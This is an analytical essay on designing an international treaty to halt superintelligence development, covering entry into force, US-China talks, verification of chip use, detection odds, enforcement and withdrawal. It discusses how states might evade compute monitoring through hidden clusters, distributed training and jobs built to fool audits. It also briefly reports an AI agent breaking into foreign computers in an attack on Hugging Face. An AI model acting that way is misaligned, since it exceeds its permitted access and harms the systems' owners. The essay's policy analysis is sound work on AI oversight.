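Someone who cannot buy chips can rent them. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained an AI model on rented servers there. The Straits Times reports that the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals on 16 November 2026. A treaty could close this gap more easily than it could stop smuggling, because the rented chips would sit in monitored data centres inside member states. Inspectors could check how foreign customers used them, and the parties could ban such customers altogether.

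### Would a market ban bring outsiders in?

The ozone treaty's trade ban worked because most countries valued trade with members more than the right to make CFCs. A government might value superintelligence much more than CFCs. In the earlier example of ten countries, giving up the forbidden product lowered each country's score by 1, and a country did better by joining once seven others had. If giving it up lowered the score by 3 instead, a country would score 1.8 by joining and 2.7 by staying out, even if all nine others were members.

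Banning AI services from states outside the treaty would hurt companies that want foreign customers, but it would do little to a military project, which has none. Refusing to sell chips to those states is a stronger threat because military projects need chips as much as companies do. It works only on states that cannot make or smuggle enough of them.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a broader market ban in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would set minimum standards for AI regulation and certify the jurisdictions that met them, rather than individual companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and exports of AI chips to those jurisdictions.

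Certifying the whole jurisdiction makes a government responsible for every company in its territory, including any it would rather not inspect. Trager and colleagues took the idea partly from the Financial Action Task Force, which 15 governments and the European Commission set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere treat business with those countries as risky. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the IMF estimated in 2021 that being listed reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

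The proposal has two large gaps as a defence against superintelligence. It covers only civilian AI, so a state could keep its certificate while its army trained a dangerous system. Customs officers cannot tell whether somebody used AI to design a washing machine, and the ozone treaty's parties abandoned a similar idea as impractical.

### When should the treaty take effect?

Most treaties bind no state until a certain number have ratified them, or formally accepted them after any vote in parliament. Negotiators choose this condition, and some choices have worked much better than others.

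| Treaty | Who had to ratify | Time until it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption | 15 months |
| NPT | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 others | 20 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | Just over 4 years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

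The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after countries that together consumed at least two-thirds of the world's CFCs had joined. This tied the requirement to how much harm members could prevent. No single country consumed a third of the world's CFCs, so none could block the treaty alone.

The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty cannot take effect until all 44 states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors have ratified it. Some governments wanted this list because they refused to give up testing while India or Pakistan could continue. India announced that it would not sign. Nine of the 44 ratifications are still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but have not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Any one of these states could have blocked the treaty alone, a danger that Bostrom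 and colleagues identified in rules that require everyone's consent.

The treaty has still done some good. Its monitoring stations have recorded North Korea's tests, and no other state openly tested a nuclear bomb between 1999 and 2025. But inspectors cannot visit the site of a suspected test until the treaty takes effect.

The Chemical Weapons Convention required ratification by any 65 states to take effect. A similar rule would be nearly useless for an AI treaty, because 65 states without an AI industry could satisfy it. The treaty would have to name the United States and China among the states that must ratify it. This would give each of them a veto, but each already has one in practice, because neither is likely to stop while the other continues.

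The rule should also cover computing capacity, though a percentage like the Montreal Protocol's could mislead. Suppose the world has chips equal to 20 million H100s and states with 99% of them ratify. The other 1%, equal to 200,000 H100s, could at full speed reach the draft's training limit in about an hour and a half and perform a thousand times as many operations in two months. Scher and colleagues make the same point about chips that escape monitoring, which are dangerous because of their absolute number, not their share of the total. A better condition would cap the combined number of AI chips in all non-party states.

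If the training ban took effect only once outsiders were below that maximum, however, the United States and China would keep racing until then. The two could instead stop as soon as they and the main chip-producing states had ratified, with Taiwan bound by its separate arrangement. Outsiders would need roughly two years to catch up, and the two countries could use that time to bring the number of outside chips below the maximum. The treaty should also let ratifying states waive an unmet condition after a fixed date, so that one reluctant supplier could not delay it for thirty years.

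### Can the treaty start small?

A treaty can start with few members or with mild obligations. Starting with few members worked for the Financial Action Task Force, whose founders controlled much of the world's banking. It would not work for a halt to AI development that left out either the United States or China, because the danger would keep growing in the country left out.

Scher and colleagues propose starting with mild obligations. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. The two governments would then set up secure communication channels, tell each other where their data centres are, and give notice of large training runs. Next they would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. The full treaty would come only in the fourth stage. This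 order follows the history of arms control, and each step would give each side evidence about whether the other keeps its word. But chips spread and algorithms improve while diplomats build trust, so a slow start would leave the final treaty with more to control.

In September 2025, the public appeal *red lines* urged governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI by the end of 2026. Governments are still far from doing so. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a non-binding statement signed by leaders of about twenty countries and the president of the European Commission. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), it asks for mandatory testing of models by companies, common standards among governments, and work on a possible UN institution that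 could verify compliance.

The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India did not sign the joint statement reported in Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* ("More than 20 countries urge binding safety measures for frontier AI"), but the Netherlands did. The Dutch signature matters more than most because the Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. But reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες* ("The 'group chat' of the world's powerful to set rules") notes that the governments pushing hardest for rules mostly use AI that others develop, and that many analysts expect little from a global body without American and Chinese support.

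President Trump told the UN the next day that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). He was more willing to deal with China directly. After Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, the two governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

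Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents the channel is for. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into foreign computers, as in the attack on Hugging Face, would be a likely case.

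Before the next summit, Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare methods of testing models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks.

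These steps resemble parts of the first two stages that Scher and colleagues describe. But neither government has promised the harder parts, such as disclosing its data centres or large training runs. Trump has also refused to slow down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him in September as saying that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and is at least a year ahead of China. In Shenzhen he said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins SI wins".

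Xi sounds more cautious. He told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to China's state news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But Xi has not offered to slow down either, and China's official plan since 2017 has been to lead the world in AI by 2030. Each government behaves like a player in the race described earlier who thinks the technology is fairly safe, or who doubts that its rival would stop.

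### Could China carry out what it signed?

Some proposals rely on institutions that China does not have. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that each country have an AI regulator that is independent of politicians and can shut down a company's project. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party. They can be very strict when its leaders want them to be, as in 2020, when they halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale days before it was due. But they are unlikely to enforce a treaty against the leaders' wishes.

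Local governments may also disobey the national government. During a campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in some provinces under-reported emissions to protect local factories until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Much of the illegal CFC-11 also came from two of these provinces, Hebei and Shandong. A successful AI company brings investment and prestige to a city, so city officials might be just as slow to find an undeclared data centre.

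This criticism applies less to the draft by Scher and colleagues than to *A Narrow Path*, because the draft puts foreign inspectors in the large data centres and lets the United States use its own intelligence to check on China. It still depends on local authorities to find small clusters, which satellites cannot easily see. Drafters could build on arrangements that already work in China, such as IAEA inspections of some civilian nuclear facilities and the central teams that eventually caught the polluters. China's leaders would also have to want the treaty to work, and they will need foreign suppliers less as Chinese chips improve.

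American politics is an obstacle too. Ratifying a treaty takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. In 2018 President Trump abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran that the Obama administration had negotiated, so Chinese diplomats could reasonably ask whether an AI treaty would survive the next American election.

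## How small a violation must AI inspectors catch, and how soon?

Even if both governments wanted an AI treaty to last, each would worry that the other was cheating. American senators had the same worry in 1988 about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based medium-range missiles. Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, admitted that the Soviets could hide some missiles in so large a country. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, he added that a secret force big enough to matter would be costly and risky to keep, and that its missiles would become less reliable because nobody could test them in flight. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the former CIA director William Colby thought the Soviets could hide several weapons but not "an effective military force".

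These answers rest on the standard of effective verification, which people often credit to Nitze. A treaty meets this standard if inspectors would detect a militarily significant violation in time for a response. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* defends the INF Treaty by the same standard.

A few hidden missiles were tolerable because each side still had thousands of other nuclear weapons, but a single hidden AI project could pose the entire danger. The standard still makes sense, though the significant violation may be much smaller, and inspectors would have to detect it early enough for governments to act before the project succeeds.

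### Kilograms, deadlines and odds

The IAEA quantifies the standard using a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material a state would need to make one bomb, allowing for some loss during manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities, which explains the earlier estimate of roughly ten bombs.

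Nuclear inspectors' deadlines for detecting missing material depend on how quickly a state could turn it into bomb parts. This would take about a week for plutonium metal, up to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and up to a year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors have traditionally aimed to detect a loss within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

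Inspectors can't measure everything, so they check a random sample large enough to give a chosen chance of detecting a theft, commonly 90% for the most sensitive material. Suppose a store has 100 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. A thief who wants 8 kilograms has to empty four. If inspectors check a share f of the containers, the chance that they miss all four empty ones is roughly (1 − f)⁴. To bring this down to 10%, they have to check 44 containers.

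Critics think the significant quantities are too large. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled designer could make a small nuclear bomb with about 1 kilogram, and that the IAEA should cut its figures to about an eighth. In the example, a thief who needs 1 kilogram has to open only one container, so inspectors would have to check 90 of the 100 containers for the same chance of detection. The IAEA has kept its figures. A state that moved fast could also turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in about a week, before the IAEA's one-month deadline for detection.

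Measurement errors add to the problem at large plants. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, without anyone being sure it was missing.

### How long 1,000 chips would need

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues replaces the significant quantity with a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and it allows clusters of at most sixteen H100 chips outside monitored sites. The more chips a violator has, the sooner it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

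If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half of an H100's maximum with 16-bit numbers, then N chips need 10²⁴ / (N × 5 × 10¹⁴) seconds, or roughly 23,000/N days. The table's last column is based on Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard data centres of each size would be to find.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Can others find the site? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | Very difficult |
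| 100 | 7.6 months | Difficult |
| 1,000 | 23 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | Easy |

Scher and colleagues give two years for sixteen chips because they assume training with 8-bit numbers, which lets an H100 work about twice as fast. A violator who trained that way would need half as long as each time listed in the table.

The draft requires each party to update its register of chips at least every 90 days, which is long enough for about 260 chips to reach the limit. Monthly checks, the IAEA's interval for separated plutonium, would be too slow for anything above about 770 chips. If governments need two weeks to respond, inspectors have to check a site with 1,000 chips at least every nine days. A site with 10,000 chips could reach the limit in little more than two days, too fast for any schedule of visits. The draft therefore requires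 continuous monitoring at every declared cluster.

Continuous monitoring has the same weakness as inspections of the plutonium plant. If inspectors can account for 99% of the work done in a data centre with 100,000 chips, the other 1% equals the output of 1,000 chips, enough to break the limit in 23 days.

Inspectors cannot schedule visits to a hidden site, so catching a violation in time depends on how long it takes to find the site. Suppose intelligence agencies search once a month and have a 20% chance each time of finding a particular cluster. A cluster of 100 chips needs more than seven months to finish, so the agencies get seven searches and a 79% chance of finding it in time. A cluster of 1,000 chips may finish after a single search, so the chance is only 20%. The 79% figure is generous because it treats the searches as independent, and a site hidden well enough to survive one search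 will probably survive the next. The most dangerous clusters therefore have several hundred to a few thousand chips, because they can finish before a slow search succeeds and are small enough that nobody can guarantee finding them.

The violator needs time to prepare. A thousand H100s cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. Collecting them in secret would itself break the draft's rules, and other states might notice a purchase or a new building months before any training began. They would get no such warning if the violator hid the chips before the treaty started. The draft gives parties 120 days to move their clusters into declared sites, and in that time 1,000 hidden chips could complete five training runs at the limit. Scher and colleagues also consider a staged version, in which parties would have to declare their largest data centres within ten days and those above 10,000 chips within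 the next thirty. They warn that staging could give states more opportunities to hide chips.

Building on an existing model is a faster way to break the treaty than training a new one. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had published the weights of many of them. The draft bans further training of such models above 10²³ operations. A thousand chips would reach that lower limit in 2.3 days, and sixteen chips, which anyone could own without monitoring, would reach it in under five months. Scher and colleagues consider sixteen chips too slow to be a practical way past the main limit, but that conclusion doesn't apply to the limit on existing models.

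### Finding the chips

Several reports since 2024 have surveyed how inspectors could do this. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached from outside, and three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work. They expect each layer, once fully developed, to be able to verify compliance largely on its own. If six independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 98% of the time. But the layers can fail together. A government that staffs a secret site with a few loyal people weakens all three layers that rely on people, and devices attached to known chips reveal nothing about hidden ones.

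| Method | Ready now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registers and tracking of chips | Within a few years | Misses chips hidden before tracking began |
| On-site inspection | Yes | Inspectors must know where to go |
| Power and satellite evidence | Yes, for large sites | Cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Checks on how chips are used | Simple versions only | Nobody has tested them thoroughly against a state that cheats |
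| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes | Depends on people talking in time |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching mainly for secret data centres, because few factories make chips and several small sites can work together on one model. Under the draft, owners would report serial numbers and give fourteen days' notice before moving any chip. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors confirmed its destruction, so owners couldn't keep good chips by reporting them as scrap.

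A chip could also help prove where it is. A server sends it a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from another machine. And if an owner unplugs a chip, inspectors can tell that something is wrong but not where the chip has gone.

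Inspectors could start visiting declared sites immediately, since counting chips, sealing equipment and installing cameras require only permission. The IAEA already has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within twelve hours of landing at an international airport. That is quick enough for a cluster of 1,000 chips, but a cluster of 100,000 could exceed the limit before the inspectors arrived.

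Power use and heat can reveal large undeclared sites. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 H100s need roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A thousand need about 1.4 megawatts, as much as many factories use. Even measurements of a site's power supply show only that it is computing heavily, and the work could be a climate simulation rather than AI. Ansari found no published figures on how often such measurements would raise a false alarm.

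### Checking what the chips are doing

The draft lets parties keep using existing AI models, so inspectors have to distinguish chips that run a model from chips that train one. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could still carry text, but the groups could not efficiently train one large model together. This arrangement needs only small changes to existing technology, but a single group of 128 chips could still reach 10²⁴ operations in about six months, so inspectors would also have to check inside the groups.

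Software can recognise AI training from a chip's power use, network traffic and memory activity. In tests that Ansari describes, such software did so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the tests took place in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically measured how well the software works when the chip's owner disguises the training.

Inspectors could also audit how the chips are used. The operator would declare every job, and inspectors would repeat a sample of them on a computer that both sides trust. They would then use power meters, or devices that intercept data between chips, to check whether the declared jobs account for all the time the chips were running. If so, no chip time was left for a secret run. Baker and colleagues think this could work, but someone would first have to build the trusted computers and develop ways to detect jobs designed to fool the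 audit.

A meter inside each chip that counted operations would be more direct. Ansari cites an estimate that companies would need eighteen months to four years to develop one, and another four years to spread the new chips widely enough. The hardware mechanisms that a treaty most needs are among the least mature of the twenty in the review. These mechanisms do not have to be impossible to defeat. A state could alter a chip's circuits in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips would be very expensive and would leave traces for inspectors to find. Ansari worries more that a state might insert a hidden flaw at the factory, which would then be in every chip.

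Until better tools exist, the draft requires chips to be switched off if inspectors cannot verify how they are used. This fallback is crude but effective, and a person on site can easily check that the chips are off. Owners would lose the use of expensive machines, so they would also have a strong reason to help develop better checks.

### Waiting for someone to talk

People who work on secret projects sometimes reveal them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check for forbidden research and considers whistleblowers and intelligence work the most effective against secret projects. An AI treaty could offer informants asylum for themselves and their families, and rewards modeled on those of the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Interviews are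 also easy to set up, but lie detectors are so unreliable that a failed test should only prompt further investigation.

Informants may report a violation too late to stop it. If each of twenty people in a secret project has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 18% within a year, but only about 1% within the 23 days that 1,000 chips need. At the same rate per person, a project with 5,000 staff would almost certainly leak within a year, and has about a 96% chance of leaking within 23 days. But the chance of a leak per person can evidently be very low in a police state. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet no defector revealed its scale until 1989.

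AI could also reduce the number of people who know about a secret project. If AI systems can do most AI research themselves, the project needs chips and a handful of trusted staff. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for this reason.

### Does software leave anything to find?

Critics conclude that nuclear inspections are a poor model for AI. Stealing plutonium leaves less of it behind, but copying a model's weights leaves the original untouched, and an idea for a better training method has no physical form.

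Inspectors can answer part of this objection by counting chips, since training large models takes many of them. But they learn less from counting chips than from weighing plutonium, because the same chip can do permitted work in the morning and forbidden work in the afternoon. Training can also spread across many places. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion internal numbers on computers on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. One such project exchanged data only once every 38 minutes. Sixty-three groups of sixteen chips, each small enough to escape monitoring, together have slightly more capacity than a cluster of 1,000 chips, though slow connections would cost them some speed. The draft makes linking them illegal, but inspectors would have to find the link before they could enforce the rule.

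The objection is strongest for research on better training methods. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For about half of these innovations, developers had needed fewer than eight H100 chips' worth of computing capacity, or around 10²¹ operations, which eight chips could perform in about three days. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable". Inspectors could therefore verify every large training run perfectly and still miss the research that makes smaller runs more dangerous.

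However, many ideas that work in small experiments on a few chips fail in a large model, and researchers need far more computing power to find out which ones work at that scale. If they test their ideas on monitored chips, inspectors can review the code for methods that did not exist when the treaty began. Most people also obey the law, and Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, but admits that this figure is speculative. I would put less weight on that guess for a government project, because its staff would have their own state's protection.

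### What inspectors learn besides compliance

An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see things that help a rival. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this trade-off makes arms control rare, because sometimes the openness states need to trust a deal would leave them too vulnerable to attack.

SIPRI's *Technology and politics* describes how each side in the Cold War listened in on the radio data that the other's missiles sent back to the ground during test flights. The data helped the United States to check how heavy a load a Soviet missile could carry, which the SALT II treaty limited, and to estimate the missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. The Soviet Union began to encrypt its data, and the two governments argued for years about how much encryption the treaty allowed. Satellite photography caused less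 trouble in the end. The Soviet Union dropped its objections to it in 1963, probably because it had realised that its own satellites would be just as useful.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, anyone who wants to train an AI model with more than 10²² operations must show inspectors all the code and data. Inspectors may not take storage devices away, but a valuable training method can be simple enough for them to remember. Automated tools could read the code and report only whether it breaks a rule, provided that both governments trust the tools and nobody can trick them. Ansari thinks engineers can ease the conflict between privacy and verification but not remove it.

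A register of every large cluster is also a list of targets. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in concentrating chips, because they are easier to disable if a party breaks the treaty. A government that fears attack will see this as a reason to keep some chips off the register, as Iran's dispute with the IAEA shows. The draft treaty allows less intrusive checks at sensitive military sites, but a state would also be tempted to cheat there.

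The trade-off is probably less severe under a halt than under a treaty that lets both sides keep racing within limits. A company loses less by revealing a training method that nobody is allowed to use on a large scale. But the method would still be valuable to a secret project, so governments would have to watch the inspectors.

### What counts as significant?

Physicists can calculate whether a bomb takes 8 kilograms of plutonium or 1, a figure the IAEA's critics argue about, but nobody can calculate how much training makes an AI system catastrophic. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and use training compute only as a stand-in for what a model can do. Baker and colleagues likewise warn that inspectors could prove a model stayed under a limit without proving it was safe.

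How long inspectors have to catch a violation depends heavily on how much computation it takes to train a dangerous AI. If it takes 10²⁶ operations, 1,000 chips would need over six years, and a run that passed 10²⁴ would be an early warning. If it takes 10²⁵, the same chips would need under eight months. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ by 2025 without causing a catastrophe, which suggests that the draft's limit left a wide margin at that time, though better methods would narrow it.

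This uncertainty also makes violations harder to judge. *Technology and politics* points out that a suspicious photograph or signal rarely settles whether a state has broken a treaty, and that politics influences how governments read the evidence. If inspectors found 300 undeclared chips, one government might think they were a forgotten research cluster, while another might suspect the start of a secret project. The governments would have about eleven weeks to settle the argument before a run on those chips could reach the limit.

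## What can be done once someone breaks an AI treaty or leaves it?

Even if all governments agreed that the 300 undeclared chips broke the treaty, they would still have to decide whether to help or punish the offender. Abram and Antonia Chayes belong to what their critics call the managerial school, which blames most breaches on vague rules or a lack of capacity. Managerialists want the parties to treat a violation as a shared problem and solve it by settling disputes, sending money and experts, and making each state's conduct easier to see. They consider punishment expensive and effective mainly against weak states.

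Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly keep their treaties and that few treaties punish violators. But they question the managerial school's view that punishment therefore matters little. They compare it to a school board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because orchestras made no more mistakes at concerts after rehearsals were cut by 75% than before. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose which treaties to join, so a good record may only mean that they avoid promises they would be tempted to break.

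Downs and his colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In one of their examples, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them, and each threatens to raise its own again if the other cheats. Threatening two periods of high tariffs is enough to protect a cut of 5%. Deeper cuts make cheating more profitable, so the punishment has to last longer. Even a threat to end the treaty for good cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

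The history of arms control gives them some support. SALT II, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1979, let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%, roughly as both sides had planned. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships after the First World War, was much more ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser were each 20% larger than announced. American officials knew or suspected that Japan was cheating, but domestic politics kept them from responding effectively.

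Downs and colleagues admit that some deep agreements, such as the INF Treaty, had no provisions for punishment. They suspect these agreements look deeper than they were because the Soviet system was collapsing at the time. They also concede that nobody can easily measure how tempted states are to cheat, so the general dispute remains open.

For AI, the answer depends on how likely leaders think a catastrophe is. In the earlier example of a race, governments that saw a 50% chance of catastrophe held back whatever their rivals did. A treaty would require little change from such governments, and the managerial methods might be enough. When governments saw a 5% chance, each wanted to race, so a ban would be very deep and would need to be enforced with punishment. In either case, some breaches, such as a forgotten research cluster or an accident at an honest company, would call for help.

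### What 224 studies found

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tested the value of treaties on a much larger scale by gathering 224 studies that measured what treaties had achieved and statistically combining the results of the 82 better ones. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders that the project took ten years and that his team went through 24,096 records to find the studies.

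Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Some others may have done harm. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably caused a rise in child labour. In other fields, including the environment and human rights, enforcement was the only feature drafters could change that seemed able to improve treaties. The finding that successful treaties worked by changing what governments regarded as normal, rather than through slow legal processes, gives some support to the managerial school.

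The evidence that enforcement makes treaties more effective is weaker than it first appears. Governments may write penalties mainly into treaties they already intend to keep, so their intentions, rather than the penalties, could explain why they comply. Trade treaties also tend to have strong enforcement, but a country that breaks one can expect its partners to retaliate for years, which may itself deter violations. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, tell policymakers only that enforcement "could" make other treaties more effective.

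The result on child labour also calls for caution. Almost every country has joined that convention, so researchers have very few non-members to compare with its members, as in studies of the NPT. This kind of research also works best on events that happen often enough to count. If a treaty prevented a single catastrophe, the data might not show it.

### Punishment that comes too late

A country hurt by an illegal tariff can retaliate until the offender removes it, which ends most of the damage. But retaliation comes too late once a state has built a superintelligence, because the state may have lost control of the system or become too powerful to punish.

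A penalty therefore deters only if others can find and stop the project before it succeeds. In the earlier race, a state that put the risk of catastrophe at 5% gained 4.5 by racing in secret, on a scale where victory was worth 10 and defeat cost 50. Suppose the others have a 79% chance of finding the project in time, as in the last section's example of 100 hidden chips. Cheating is then not worthwhile if they end the project and impose a penalty above about 1.2. With 1,000 hidden chips, that chance falls to 20%, and the penalty would have to exceed 18. Governments can make up for slow detection with harsher threats, but the threats soon become hard to believe.

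Scher and colleagues want governments to act before a dangerous model finishes training. Once it is trained, inspectors would have to control every computer that could run it, as well as those that could train another. Seizing the original chips would not recover copies of the model already sent elsewhere.

Governments would have much more time to respond if the parties destroyed all existing AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a violator might then need a decade or more. They decided against this option because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and they think monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules can make up for the shorter warning.

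### The steps from a question to an air strike

Under the draft treaty, a party that suspects another of a violation first sends it a question. The accused must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the treaty's executive council can order a challenge inspection, and the accused must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site, which would make it harder to move chips out before the inspectors arrive.

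If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions". These include hacking a project to disrupt it, seizing chips, and destroying data centres by military force. Protective actions are meant as a last resort, after trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but a party may skip those steps in an emergency.

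Any party may take protective action on its own if it has credible evidence that somebody is trying to build a superintelligence. It must say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the threat as an excuse to annex territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise in advance not to retaliate. The council judges whether the action was justified, but only after the action has begun.

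The ordinary procedure is fast enough for small violations. Questioning the accused government and inspecting the site could take about a week, while 1,000 chips take 23 days to reach the training limit. But a site with 10,000 chips could reach it before the government had to explain itself. The emergency clause would then apply, and the state that decided to attack would also judge whether the evidence was good enough.

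The legal basis for an attack is doubtful too. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but a training run falls well short of that. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Parties to an AI treaty could agree not to object to such strikes on each other, but they could not waive the rights of a state outside the treaty.

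Scher and colleagues cite several attacks on weapons programmes as precedents, including the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Stuxnet, a computer program that the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. In 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing weapons inspectors. None of these attacks ended the dispute over the country's weapons programme. Iran replaced the centrifuges, Iraq kept inspectors out for nearly four years, and Iran has kept them away from the bombed sites since 2025. Destroying AI chips might have a more lasting effect, because most countries cannot make new ones.

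### Giving notice and handing over the chips

A state could also leave the treaty instead of breaking it. Most treaties allow this after a short wait and let the departing state keep everything it has built.

| Treaty | Notice required | What a departing state must give up |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | Nothing |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Nothing |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | Nothing |
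| Draft AI treaty | 12 months | Its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips |

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that gives notice of withdrawal must spend the next twelve months moving this hardware out of the country into approved hands or making it permanently unusable. Other states may still take protective action against it after it leaves. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond any withdrawal rule they could readily find. It would close the gap that North Korea used, because a state could no longer prepare for a forbidden project as a member and then finish it legally after leaving.

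The rule works only if inspectors stay while the chips are being removed. If a state gave notice and expelled them the same day, it could use 1,000 chips to complete fifteen runs at the training limit before the year was over. A government that thinks its supreme interests require it to leave is also unlikely to hand over its best computers voluntarily. The rule would mainly give the other parties an early, clear warning. A state that refused to surrender its chips would be breaking the treaty while still a member, so the others would not have to wait for evidence of a secret training run.

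Scher and colleagues mention stronger methods that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently shut down the chips. Countries could put their most important data centres on the territory of a third state, which could confiscate them. Factories could also make chips that stop working unless several governments regularly renew their licences.

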